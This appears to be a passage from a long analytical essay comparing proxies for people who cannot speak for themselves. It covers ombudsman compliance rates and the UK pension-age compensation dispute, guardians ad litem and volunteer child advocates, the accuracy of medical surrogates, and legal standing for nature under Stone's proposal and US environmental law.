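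The European Ombudsman handled 54 per cent more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, partly because people had learned of the office from AI tools. Inadmissible complaints rose by 86 per cent. Some complainants had gone to the Ombudsman before contacting the institution concerned, and many had named an institution that wasn't responsible for their problem.

### What a compliance rate counts

EU institutions accepted 72 per cent (70 of 97) of the proposals that the European Ombudsman made in cases closed in 2024, down from 82 per cent a year earlier, according to the Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026). In cases of public importance, they accepted 67 per cent.

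The acceptance rate varied by type of proposal. Institutions accepted 89 per cent of "solution proposals", which outline a way to settle a particular case, and 78 per cent of suggestions for improvement. Both figures are above the overall rate of 72 per cent, so the rate for formal recommendations, the only other type, must have been below it. The office called the responses to these recommendations "disappointing" and thought that a constructive reply is hard to obtain once a case needs a public finding of maladministration.

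An ombudsman could raise the acceptance rate by proposing more solutions and making fewer recommendations, even if no institution behaved any better. Anjinho's strategy puts more emphasis on early dialogue, which may well help complainants but will make any rise in the rate hard to interpret.

The rate can also understate an ombudsman's influence because it leaves out cases that an institution settles before any formal proposal, and changes that take years. For example, the office looked into the Commission's dealings with tobacco lobbyists in 2016 and praised the Commission's new safeguards in 2025.

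Two British ombudsmen have much higher compliance rates. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who covers UK government departments and the health service in England, achieves more than 99 per cent, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). For complaints about English councils and social care, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* gives a figure of 99.9 per cent in 2025–26. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives only 69 per cent, but Welsh public bodies are unlikely to be that much less willing to comply. The Welsh figure is the share of recommendations due during the year that bodies carried out on time, while the European figure counts a positive reply, which may be only a promise.

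Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises a letter in which Karl Banister, of the Parliamentary Ombudsman's office, attributed high compliance with the office's recommendations to careful investigation. Some of the compliance is probably also due to modest requests, since ombudsmen mostly ask for an apology, a small payment or a change of procedure. Like the developer facing a veto in Romer and Rosenthal's model, they have a reason to ask for no more than the other side will accept. Suppose an ombudsman makes 99 recommendations costing £500 each and one costing £3.5 billion, and the government refuses only the last. Compliance is 99 per cent, but complainants receive only about 0.001 per cent of the recommended money.

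Few complaints get as far as a recommendation. Beyond the Vote (2026) quotes critics of the Parliamentary Ombudsman who pointed out that only 722 cases received a detailed investigation in 2024–25, less than 2 per cent of the office's decisions on complaints. When an MP asked how many compensation recommendations the government had rejected since 2010, a minister replied that it keeps no central record (Parallel Parliament, *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman*, 2026).

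### Cogent reasons for rejecting a finding

In England, a minister who rejects an ombudsman's finding may have to justify doing so in court. The leading case began with government leaflets about company pensions. Parliament had tightened the rules after the publisher Robert Maxwell plundered his employees' pension funds, and a 1996 leaflet said the government had wanted to remove any worries about the safety of such pensions, although the new rules did not guarantee them. According to Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*, the Ombudsman reported in 2006 that government leaflets had misled people by not warning them that they could lose their pensions if a scheme closed. The minister disagreed, arguing that nobody should rely on a brief introduction.

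In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that a minister may reject an Ombudsman's finding only for cogent reasons, and that preferring his own view is not one. It rejected both the Ombudsman's argument that her findings stood unless a court quashed them and the minister's argument that he could prefer his own view as long as it was rational. The minister's test would have let him reject a finding that a leaflet was misleading whenever reasonable people could disagree about it. Under the court's test he has to give a reason for departing from the Ombudsman's conclusion, such as evidence she had overlooked. The court held that he had not given a cogent reason for rejecting her finding on the leaflets.

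The rule is weaker for remedies. A minister who refuses a recommended remedy must justify the refusal "in the parliamentary arena", according to the judgment, as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases*. A year later, in a case about the near-collapse of the insurer Equitable Life, the High Court confirmed that the test applies directly only to findings (*Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty’s Treasury*). It also decided that some of the government's reasons for rejecting findings were not cogent. In 2010 a new government set aside £1.5 billion to compensate policyholders for losses of about £4.3 billion.

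*Bradley* created a stricter duty to answer than the one under the Welsh Commissioner's section 20 power, because a judge can examine the answer. But a government with good enough reasons can still refuse to pay.

### The women's pension-age dispute

The largest test of the rule concerns women born in the 1950s. A 1995 law set women's state pension age to rise from 60 to 65, and a later law sped up the change. From 2018 to 2024, the Ombudsman investigated how the Department for Work and Pensions had told these women about the change. It found that poor decisions between 2005 and 2007 had delayed personal letters by 28 months, and proposed payments of £1,000 to £2,950.

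About 3.5 million women were in the affected group, so paying all of them would cost between £3.5 billion and £10.3 billion. The government refused to pay in December 2024. Campaigners from Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) sued, and the government withdrew its decision shortly before trial because officials had not shown ministers a relevant research report from 2007. In January 2026 it refused again (UK Government, *Government’s new decision*, 2026).

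| The Ombudsman's conclusion | What a minister needs in order to reject it | The government's response in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maladministration: the letters went out 28 months late | Cogent reasons | Accepted, with an apology |
| Injustice: women lost chances to plan and some control over their finances | Cogent reasons | Rejected the Ombudsman's approach |
| Remedy: compensation | A rational decision, defended in Parliament | Refused |

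The lawsuit had forced the government to consider the missing research, but the findings strengthened the government's case. The research covered pension forecasts that the department had posted to people who had not requested them. Only 59 per cent of women in their fifties and 30 per cent of people in their forties had read any of theirs. The government argued that most of the women would not have read and remembered an earlier letter either, and that by 2006 only 10 to 15 per cent of them did not know that the pension age was changing.

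The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality replies in *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026) that a woman could know the pension age was rising without realising that her own had changed. It also says that the Ombudsman found a loss of personal control, which a woman could suffer even if she would have made the same choices. A court might accept the government's doubts about letters, because they go beyond a preference for its own view. The government's answer on personal control looks weaker, because it mostly treats injustice as a matter of what a woman would have known or done.

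Even on the government's narrow view, some women suffered injustice. If 10 to 15 per cent were unaware, and about 16 per cent of those would have read a letter (the share of people with little or no pensions knowledge who read their forecast), between 56,000 and 84,000 women suffered injustice. Paying them would cost roughly £56 million to £250 million. But hardly anyone can prove what she knew twenty years ago, and the government estimated that assessing claims individually would cost £275 million in administration. A flat payment would avoid that expense but would go mostly to women who, in the government's view, had suffered no injustice.

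The Ombudsman, Paula Sussex, told MPs that she had no power to compel the government and that it was for Parliament to decide whether the government had done enough. The summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026) also quotes her as saying that such refusals are rare. Professional Pensions' *Andy Burnham clarifies stance on Waspi compensation* (2026) reports that Burnham, now Prime Minister, called for "recompense" in June but accepted a day later that the decision was final.

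WASPI has sued again, and in August was waiting for a judge to decide whether the case could proceed. UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026) records that on 19 October a minister, asked about possible payment schemes, pointed to the January decision. The next day he put the cost of the litigation at about £120,000 plus VAT (UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026)), roughly 1/29,000 of the cheapest blanket payment. If the government loses, it will have to reconsider, but it may refuse a third time because the court cannot order compensation. A duty to give good reasons does little to deter refusal, since giving them costs so much less than paying compensation.

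### Awards that bind banks and insurers

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service decides customers' complaints about banks, insurers and other financial businesses, and it can make those firms pay. Its statute tells it to decide by what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. An investigator first gives an opinion, which settles most cases. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision. That decision binds the firm only if the customer accepts it, and the customer can then enforce the award in court. A customer who rejects the decision can still sue. Meta's Oversight Board has a narrower power, since its rulings on individual posts are binding but it can only advise on general policy.

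The firm cannot appeal simply because it thinks the ombudsman was wrong. It can ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, but a lawsuit over one customer rarely makes sense because awards are capped, now at more than £400,000, and most are far smaller.

Firms do sue when one decision could affect thousands of others. In 2011 the British Bankers' Association challenged the approach that the regulator and the Ombudsman took to payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many borrowers who did not need it or could not claim on it. The banks lost, and firms later paid customers more than £38 billion. That is several times the largest estimate for the pension-age scheme, so complaints can succeed even when compensation is very expensive. The Ombudsman was not solely responsible for the payments, because the regulator also set rules for handling these complaints and could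 punish firms that broke them.

This arrangement depends on a customer who can accept or refuse the award, which an unborn person cannot do and a young child could do only through a guardian.

### South Africa's binding remedies

South Africa's Public Protector investigates misconduct in government, and the constitution lets the office "take appropriate remedial action". For years, officials treated its remedies as advice. In 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported on about 246 million rand of public spending at President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla. She said he should repay a reasonable part of the cost of features unrelated to security, including a swimming pool, an amphitheatre and a chicken run. The police minister concluded that Zuma owed nothing, and the National Assembly agreed.

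In March 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled in *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly* that Zuma had to comply with the report's remedy. Such a remedy binds unless a court sets it aside, although the court noted that some remedies may be less than binding because of their wording and nature. The Treasury calculated that Zuma owed 7.8 million rand, about 3 per cent of the total spending. He paid it that September, after paying nothing in the two years when he could treat the report as advice.

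Binding force also gave people who disliked a report a strong reason to go to court. Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, lost several important cases:

- In 2017 Mkhwebane instructed a parliamentary committee to begin changing the central bank's constitutional mandate. The High Court set that remedy aside within months. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld an order that she personally pay 15 per cent of the bank's legal costs in a related case.
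- In 2019 the High Court set aside a report on a state-backed dairy project, partly because the investigation had neglected the poor farmers whom the project was supposed to benefit.
- In 2020 it set aside a report on donations to Cyril Ramaphosa's campaign to lead the governing party, and the Constitutional Court dismissed an appeal the next year.

Challenging a remedy did not automatically suspend it, so people could have to go to court twice, first to pause it and then to overturn it. In 2023 the National Assembly voted to remove Mkhwebane for misconduct and incompetence.

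It is hard to say how much of this was due to the ruling and how much to Mkhwebane. A careless Public Protector would have written bad reports in any case. But the central bank could easily have ignored bad advice, whereas it had to go to court to get a bad order set aside. The dairy case also shows that binding power doesn't make an investigator pay attention to the people least able to make themselves heard.

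### What binding force costs

Figures on caseloads and speed do not consistently show that ombudsmen with binding powers are slower or more formal than those who can only advise. In theory they should be, because the other side deserves a full hearing before it has to pay. The *Annual Report and Accounts year ended 31 March 2026* of the Financial Ombudsman Service describes its task as settling disputes "quickly and with minimal formality", and the service received more than 300,000 complaints in the year to March 2025. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who can only advise, had a queue of over 3,300 cases in early 2026. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) reports that, without action, the office expected the queue to exceed 5,500 and the wait for a caseworker to exceed twelve months. The European Ombudsman took an average of 150 days to complete an inquiry in 2025. Staffing and the type of complaint probably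 affect speed more than legal force does, since a disputed bank charge is much easier to investigate than a decade of pension policy.

Litigation is a more obvious drawback of the South African system, but advisory findings can lead to it too. The pension-age investigation has led to three court challenges so far, the first against the Ombudsman for defining the injustice too narrowly. WASPI spent £364,506 on the second, which the government settled days before the hearing, and recovered about half. Part of the expense arose because the Ombudsman's conclusions had some legal weight but did not settle the matter.

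Caution is the hardest drawback to measure, because nobody can count the findings that an ombudsman decided not to make. Mkhwebane's record does not suggest that binding power made her cautious, though the prospect of paying legal costs personally might make a successor cautious. Advisory ombudsmen also have reasons to be cautious, because a refused recommendation lowers their compliance rate and reminds other public bodies that they can refuse too.

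Binding power has also made the Financial Ombudsman Service a political target. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed requiring the service to find that a firm acted fairly if the firm had followed the regulator's relevant rules. The change would make decisions more predictable for firms but leave the service less free to help customers whom those rules had failed to protect.

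## Guardians and surrogates for children and incapacitated adults

Courts and hospitals have long relied on proxies who speak for one child or one patient at a time, unlike an ombudsman. There are enough of these cases for researchers to measure how often judges take the proxies' advice and, for some patients, how often the proxies are right.

### Guardians, lawyers and surrogates

A guardian ad litem (Latin for "for the lawsuit") is someone a judge appoints to look after a child's interests in one case. The guardian meets the child, talks to parents, teachers and social workers, reads the files and tells the judge what would be best for the child. The judge then decides, and the guardian's job ends with the case. US federal law has required states to provide such a representative in child protection cases since 1974 (Duquette, Orlebeke and colleagues, *Children's Justice*, 2021). The guardian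 may be a lawyer or a trained volunteer. Guardians also work in disputes between parents. In New Hampshire, they investigate high-conflict family cases as neutral parties, often after mediation has failed (Dartmouth Policy Research Shop, 2026). In a few lawsuits, a guardian has appeared for future generations.

A lawyer who takes instructions from the child represents what the child wants. Suppose a twelve-year-old in foster care wants to go home to a father who drinks heavily. A guardian who thinks the home is unsafe will recommend that she stay in care. Her lawyer can try to change her mind but, if she insists, has to argue for sending her home.

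A health-care surrogate, usually a close relative, makes medical decisions for an adult who can no longer make them. In most of the United States, the surrogate's refusal of a treatment binds the doctors unless a court intervenes, so the surrogate has a veto, while the guardian can only advise. Surrogates use this power often. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that at least 70 per cent of deaths in US intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and that only about 5 per cent of the patients can make that decision themselves.

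| Proxy | What the proxy argues for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian ad litem | What the guardian judges best for the child | The judge |
| Child's own lawyer | What the child wants | The judge |
| Health-care surrogate | What the patient would have chosen or, if nobody knows, what is best for the patient | The surrogate, unless a court overrides the decision |

### When the two standards disagree

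Suppose a 50-year-old Jehovah's Witness arrives at a hospital unconscious after a car crash and will die without a blood transfusion. For years she has told her family that she would refuse blood even to save her life. A surrogate applying the best-interests standard, who thinks survival is better for her than death, would agree to the transfusion, while one applying substituted judgment would refuse it because she would have refused.

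Living by her faith is arguably part of what is good for her, but counting it makes the best-interests standard depend on her own values, which brings it much closer to substituted judgment. UK law combines the two in roughly this way. Elsewhere, surrogates usually follow the patient's written instructions if there are any, otherwise use substituted judgment, and turn to best interests only when nobody knows enough about what the patient wanted.

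If the patient were her four-year-old son, substituted judgment would be impossible because he is too young to have settled views about religion or death. A court would almost certainly order the transfusion.

### How often judges follow the advice

Judges follow most of what children's proxies recommend. Caliber Associates' *Evaluation of CASA Representation* (2004) studied volunteer guardians in the United States, known as Court Appointed Special Advocates (CASA). Courts accepted every recommendation in 61 per cent of the 1,994 children's cases with a recorded response, and rejected every one in 0.5 per cent. The average case had 28 accepted recommendations and four rejected ones.

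In England, family court advisers from a public body called Cafcass report to judges when separated parents disagree about where a child should live or whom the child should see. The Law Gazette describes a Cafcass-commissioned study of 170 such cases, 140 of which had both a report and an order to compare. The order fully matched the report in 107 cases, matched it subject to a later review in 20, partly matched it in eight and went against it in five.

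These figures don't show that the advice changed the decision, because a judge who reads the same file may reach the same view alone, and an experienced adviser knows what the local judge will accept. Cafcass (2016) also surveyed its own advisers about first hearings. In 150 cases that the parents had not fully settled, the adviser's advice at the hearing matched the outcome exactly in 61 per cent and at least partly in 81 per cent. This advice matched the outcome better than the letter Cafcass had sent the court beforehand. Advisers said new facts came up on the day, which is probably true, but they had also had a chance to see which way the case was going.

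Acceptance also does not seem to depend on how much work the proxy has done. In Caliber's data, the hours volunteers spent on a case made no difference to whether the court accepted all their recommendations. Male volunteers had more than four times the odds of female volunteers of having all their recommendations accepted. The size of that gap is very uncertain because there were few men, but the gap is hard to explain by the quality of the advice.

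Judges who rely heavily on an adviser also take on the adviser's blind spots. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *Everyday business* (2025) reviewed 298 closed files from three family courts in England and Wales. Somebody had raised domestic abuse in 87 per cent of them. Contact orders closely followed the recommendations in the welfare reports, but abuse was central to those recommendations in only 11 per cent of the reports. Not all the allegations will have been true, and the Commissioner's job is to press the case of victims. Still, the courts held a hearing to establish the facts in only 4 per cent of cases, so the advisers mostly wrote their reports without knowing whether the abuse had happened.

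Courts had appointed a separate guardian for the child in only 3 per cent of the files, and magistrates said they relied solely on Cafcass for children's views. In the hearings that the Commissioner's researchers observed, what the children said mattered more than their age. Courts gave little weight to the views of children who did not want to see a parent. Courts had ordered some older children to see or live with a parent against their wishes, and the arrangements had broken down.

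### Whether volunteer advocates help

The volunteer programme began in Seattle in 1977, on the theory that an ordinary person with one or two cases could give a child more time than an overworked professional. By the time of Caliber's evaluation, it had 70,000 volunteers. Under national standards, volunteers should receive at least 30 hours of training before they start.

The programme is hard to evaluate because judges tend to give volunteers the worst cases. In the national survey that Caliber used, caseworkers rated 40 per cent of children with a volunteer as at severe risk, against 14 per cent of children without one. *Who gets a CASA volunteer?*, which covered a whole population of foster children over two years, also found that volunteers got the more complex and severe cases. Simply comparing the outcomes of children with and without volunteers would therefore make the volunteers look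 harmful.

Even after Caliber adjusted for age, past abuse, the caseworker's list of risks and other differences, 89 per cent of children with a volunteer whose cases had closed had spent time in care outside the home, compared with 18 per cent of those without one. Volunteers are very unlikely to have caused a fivefold difference, and Caliber thought its adjustment had not fully accounted for how children were selected to have volunteers. Across 16 measures of development, behaviour and exposure to violence, the only difference between the groups was that adolescents with a volunteer reported slightly less support from adults.

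The clearest gain was in the number of services children received, which averaged about six for those with a volunteer and five for those without. However, caseworkers judged that both groups had around 65 per cent of their needs met. Volunteers spent 2.7 hours a month on Black children's cases and 4.3 on other children's.

Random assignment would solve the selection problem, but Caliber found only one earlier study that had used it, Abramson (1991), which examined a programme that recruited minority and bilingual volunteers. Among cases still open at the end, 20 per cent of children with a volunteer had a plan to return to their parents, compared with 9 per cent of those without, and far fewer had a plan for long-term foster care. Among closed cases, however, children with a volunteer were less likely to be living permanently with parents or guardians and more likely to be adopted. The study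 was small, and its results don't clearly show which group did better.

Two later evaluations used much larger sets of records and reached opposite conclusions about permanency, which means leaving foster care for a lasting home with parents, adopters or a guardian. *The effect of CASA on child Welfare permanency outcomes* weighted the records of 31,754 Texas children to make those with and without a volunteer comparable. It found that children with a volunteer had lower odds both of reaching a permanent home and of returning to their parents. In Ohio, researchers at a state university centre compared children within the same county and found that those with a volunteer spent less time in care and were more likely to return to their families. Ohio CASA, the volunteers' own association, commissioned that study and announced the results in *First-of-its-kind study reveals positive impact CASA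 volunteers have on Ohio children*.

Kathleen LaValle, who heads the volunteer programme in Dallas, replied to the Texas study that the difference in reunification was under 2.5 per cent and that judges, not volunteers, decide where children go. Her point about the size of the difference is fair. But her argument about judges would also deny volunteers credit for good outcomes, and it seems to understate their influence, given how often courts follow their recommendations.

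Neither study can rule out that judges saw something in a case that the records left out. The Texas result deserves somewhat more weight because it appeared in a refereed journal. But it doesn't establish that volunteers do harm, because a volunteer who rightly warns against sending a child home also lowers the reunification rate. *Establishing CASA as an Evidence-Based Practice* (Lawson and Berrick, 2013) concluded that there was not enough evidence to call the programme evidence-based, and the later studies have not changed this.

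### Lawyers for children

The evidence for lawyers is a little stronger. The Foster Children's Project in Palm Beach County, Florida, gives foster children lawyers who must argue for the child's expressed wishes. Zinn and Peters (2015), in *Expressed‐Interest Legal Representation for Children in Substitute Care*, found that the project's clients left care for adoption at a higher rate than other children, and so reached permanent homes at a higher rate overall. The project had no detectable effect on how fast children returned to their parents.

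An earlier evaluation of the same project, Zinn and Slowriver's *Expediting Permanency* (2008), describes the design. It compared 1,201 children whom the project represented with 132 whom legal ethics required it to turn away because its parent organisation had already acted for an opposing member of the family, for example in the mother's divorce. The comparison is valid if that earlier case is unrelated to how quickly a child finds a home. That is plausible but not certain, because parents who once needed a lawyer over a divorce or domestic violence may differ from those who did not.

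The table shows how fast the project's clients left care compared with the other children, so a value of 2 would mean twice the rate. Zinn and Slowriver ran the analysis on two sets of records.

| Type of exit | Court records | Child welfare agency's records |
|---|---|---|
| Any permanent home | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| Adoption or guardianship | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Long-term custody | 1.73 | 3.53 |
| Return to parents | 1.23 (not significant) | 1.02 (not significant) |

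Campaigners have quoted the most favourable of these numbers. The *Preliminary Toolkit Counsel for Children (2026)* says that children with lawyers reached permanency "at rates up to 3.5 times greater". In the Palm Beach evaluation, a figure of that size appears only for long-term custody, and only in the agency's records. The increase across all kinds of permanent home was 38 or 59 per cent.

The lawyers pressed their cases hard, filing about 46 per cent more motions than were filed in other children's cases, and judges did not refuse a larger share of them. Judges and lawyers liked this approach, but social workers complained that the project hurried children into adoption before their parents had time to change. The complaint is serious because the clients were so young. The project began with children aged three and under, and its average client was four. A baby cannot instruct a lawyer,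 so the lawyers must often have decided for themselves what their clients wanted. The service was also expensive, at $1.7 million a year for about 350 children.

Duquette and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a cheaper approach, training the lawyers children already had. The trial covered 263 lawyers and 4,274 children in Georgia and Washington State. Half the lawyers got two days of training in skills such as understanding the child's world and building a theory of the case, followed by regular coaching. The others worked as usual.

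The trained lawyers reported working differently. In Georgia they met with the children more often and argued more for services, and in Washington they spent more time on strategy and tried harder to resolve cases by agreement. Because the lawyers were describing their own work soon after training, they may have reported what they knew was expected of them.

The effect on children was smaller. Over three years, children with trained lawyers left for permanent homes about 16 per cent faster in Washington and 17 per cent faster in Georgia, but neither result was statistically significant. In the first six months, Washington's children left 40 per cent faster, which was significant. Most of the Washington children who got a lawyer that early were over 12. But the evaluators tested two periods in each of two states, and four such tests would have about a one-in-five chance of producing at least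 one significant result even if the training did nothing. The six-month finding is promising, and researchers should try to repeat it.

Children's lawyers in Washington are supposed to follow the child's wishes, yet those trained in the trial were, if anything, less likely to say that they had argued for what the child wanted. This surprised the trial's organisers, though the difference was only borderline significant. Duquette and colleagues suggest that lawyers who know more about trauma and child development may take a child's stated wishes less literally, or may persuade the child to change their mind before the hearing. Either would bring the lawyer's role somewhat closer to a guardian's.

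Training may matter more than the proxy's profession. In a 1986 study that Caliber summarises, lawyers, law students and lay volunteers who took the same four-day course performed about equally well, and all three groups did more for the children than lawyers without training. Courts do not always require training. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardian ad Litem Program* (2018) found that the state's board had set few standards for guardians and not supervised them enough.

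Duquette and colleagues also question whether a child's lawyer should be judged by the effect on permanency. Nobody judges a defence lawyer by whether the client's sentence suits the state, and a child whom the state may take from home arguably has the same right to a lawyer regardless of the outcome. This is a good argument for giving a twelve-year-old a lawyer, but a weaker one for a baby, who has no say with or without one.

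### How well surrogates guess

Researchers have directly tested whether health-care surrogates can predict what patients would want, which foster care records can't show about guardians and children. They describe a hypothetical illness, such as a coma after a major stroke, to a patient who can still answer, and ask whether the patient would want a ventilator or resuscitation. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answer.

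Shalowitz and colleagues' *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment wishes, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were mostly spouses, children and others who knew the patient well. They were right 68 per cent of the time, which for a yes-or-no question is closer to chance than to perfect accuracy. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and those who had already discussed the patient's wishes did no better than those who had not.

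Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found a median accuracy of 71 per cent, although it includes some studies from the 1990s and so is only partly a new test. The range, from 33 to 100 per cent, is more informative than the median. In one of the included studies, accuracy averaged 63 per cent but varied from 17 to 97 per cent depending on the scenario.

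Surrogates may predict a patient's choice accurately only because most patients choose the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) reported 76.5 per cent agreement overall between surrogates and patients. Surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Once the researchers adjusted for chance agreement, the surrogates' knowledge of the patient added almost nothing to their accuracy.

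The evidence on how to improve surrogates' accuracy is mixed. In one study of 50 pairs, cited in the dementia review, surrogates who had talked with the patient about treatment were considerably more accurate, though families who have such talks may already know each other better. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, concludes from earlier research that neither formal nor informal planning easily improves accuracy, and that talking mainly makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

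*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) summarises another review, which found higher accuracy when the scenario was extreme, when surrogates had to choose an answer, and when researchers told them to use substituted judgment. The first two conditions make the test easier without teaching the surrogate anything. The instruction may help, because many surrogates don't use substituted judgment unprompted. In one survey, 78 per cent said they paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Surrogates' confidence may also be a poor guide to their accuracy. Among surrogates for African-American dialysis patients, it had little connection with whether they shared the patient's goals.

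Some researchers propose algorithms that would predict an incapacitated patient's choice. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Twenty-one liked the idea, though surrogates wanted to make the decision themselves and worried that hospitals might use a prediction to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's preferences.

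### Parties nobody can ever ask

All of these accuracy figures depend on patients who can answer. Even those patients can only say what they would want in an imagined coma, and nobody can check whether they would still want it in a real one. For a young child, the check is possible years later. The invented county could find adults who had a guardian twenty years ago and ask whether the guardian had understood them. No such check is ever possible for an animal, or for the unborn before the decision is made.

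Surrogates are right about two-thirds of the time, but a proxy for the unborn could do better or worse, depending mostly on the question. The stroke study suggests that when nearly everyone wants the same thing, a stranger can speak for them accurately. This supports Thompson's view that a proxy can safely say future people will not want toxic chemicals. When people disagree, a surrogate has to know the particular person, and decades of marriage often aren't enough. A proxy who takes sides on such a question for the unborn knows even less about the people they represent.

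## Legal standing and binding protection for nature and animals

Courts appoint guardians for children and incapacitated adults. The law professor Christopher Stone proposed the same arrangement for forests, rivers and oceans in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972). Stone answered the objection that a river cannot speak by pointing out that corporations, universities and infants cannot speak in court either, so lawyers speak for them.

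### What a guardian for a river would change

Stone wanted natural objects to count in court in their own right, though he did not mean that nobody should ever cut down a tree. He thought an object would count in this way only if someone could bring a case on its behalf, the court took the injury to it into account, and the remedy benefited it.

American streams had none of these protections under ordinary property law. Only a downstream landowner could sue a polluter, and only over harm to the landowner. In one of Stone's examples, a factory's pollution costs 100 landowners $100 a year each, $10,000 in total, but no owner has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. In another, the pollution does $10,000 of damage to the stream but only $3,000 to the owners who sue. If cleaning up would cost $6,000, the factory will pay the owners and keep polluting, and none of the money will go towards repairing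 the stream. If a guardian could claim the full $10,000, cleaning up would be cheaper for the factory.

Under Stone's proposal, an environmental group could ask a court to make it the guardian of a threatened place, such as a river. The group could then inspect the land, monitor pollution, speak at official hearings and sue. The court could replace a guardian that had a conflict of interest, and a state's attorney general might supervise the guardian, since there would be no human client to do so. If the guardian lost a case, the result would bind the river, so opponents of a project could not regroup under a new name and sue again.

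Stone thought a guardian could tell what nature needs, much as he could tell when his lawn needed water. That is reasonable for a poisoned stream but less convincing when restoring a river means removing a dam. Removing it would bring back migrating fish but drain a reservoir where birds now nest. The guardian would have to choose between the fish and the birds, and could not determine the right choice from the river's condition.

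### Who may sue for a valley

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972). The Forest Service had approved a $35 million Disney ski resort, designed for 14,000 visitors a day, in Mineral King, a quiet valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, argued that officials had broken several laws, including a limit on the acreage of resort permits. To establish standing, it relied on its long record of defending the mountains and chose not to claim that its members used the valley.

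The Court ruled against the club by four votes to three. It accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife could be a legal injury, but required that the party suing be "himself among the injured". The majority thought that otherwise anyone with a sincere interest in a subject could sue the government over it.

Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone in a dissent and argued that the valley itself should be the plaintiff, with people who hiked, fished or camped there as its legitimate spokesmen. He also said that industries tend to gain control over the government agencies that regulate them, in reply to those who thought these agencies already acted as nature's guardians. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, which tracks such cases, calls the dissent a cornerstone of the rights-of-nature movement.

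The majority's rule is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a group only needs members who use the place. Once in court, it may also argue for the public interest. The Sierra Club amended its complaint to meet the rule. The rule is a bigger obstacle when the animals live far away. In 1992 the Court denied standing to conservationists who had visited the habitats of endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka, because they hoped to return but had no definite plans. The guardian Stone proposed would not have needed plans to travel.

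Standing lets a proxy force an agency to defend its decision in court. But the judge only applies existing rules, as with the invented county's advocate. If Mineral King had been the plaintiff, its lawyers would still have had to show that the permit was too large or that officials had broken some other rule.

Lawsuits also delay projects, and the delay can matter as much as the ruling. A district court halted Disney's Mineral King resort project in 1969. Disney never built it, and in 1978 Congress added the valley to Sequoia National Park.

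### A law that requires a study

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to publish a study, called an environmental impact statement, before they approve a major project that would significantly affect the environment. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court decided how much protection this requirement gives. The Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State and estimated that it might reduce a herd of some 30,000 mule deer by 15 per cent, while the state's game department thought development could more than halve the herd. The Forest Service published its estimate, noted the state's view and approved a resort with 16 lifts.

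An appeals court held that the agency first needed a complete plan for limiting the damage. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, noting in its judgment (reproduced on FindLaw) that the agency could lawfully have gone ahead even if it had expected to lose every deer. The Act prohibits "uninformed - rather than unwise" decisions. It therefore resembles a duty to answer, except that a court can check how thoroughly the agency has described the harm.

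In 2025 the Court weakened that check. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, and the federal railway regulator had written more than 3,600 pages on its effects. An appeals court still found the study inadequate because it contained too little analysis of the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The opinion, excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, describes the Act as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Judges must now defer substantially to agencies on what a study covers, and agencies need not examine the effects of separate projects. Courts do not always have to cancel an approval even when the study is flawed, according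 to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* supports the ruling, arguing that lower courts had turned a duty to study environmental effects into a means of blocking infrastructure. It also notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger under NEPA. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* warns that the reasoning could help undo environmental law more widely.

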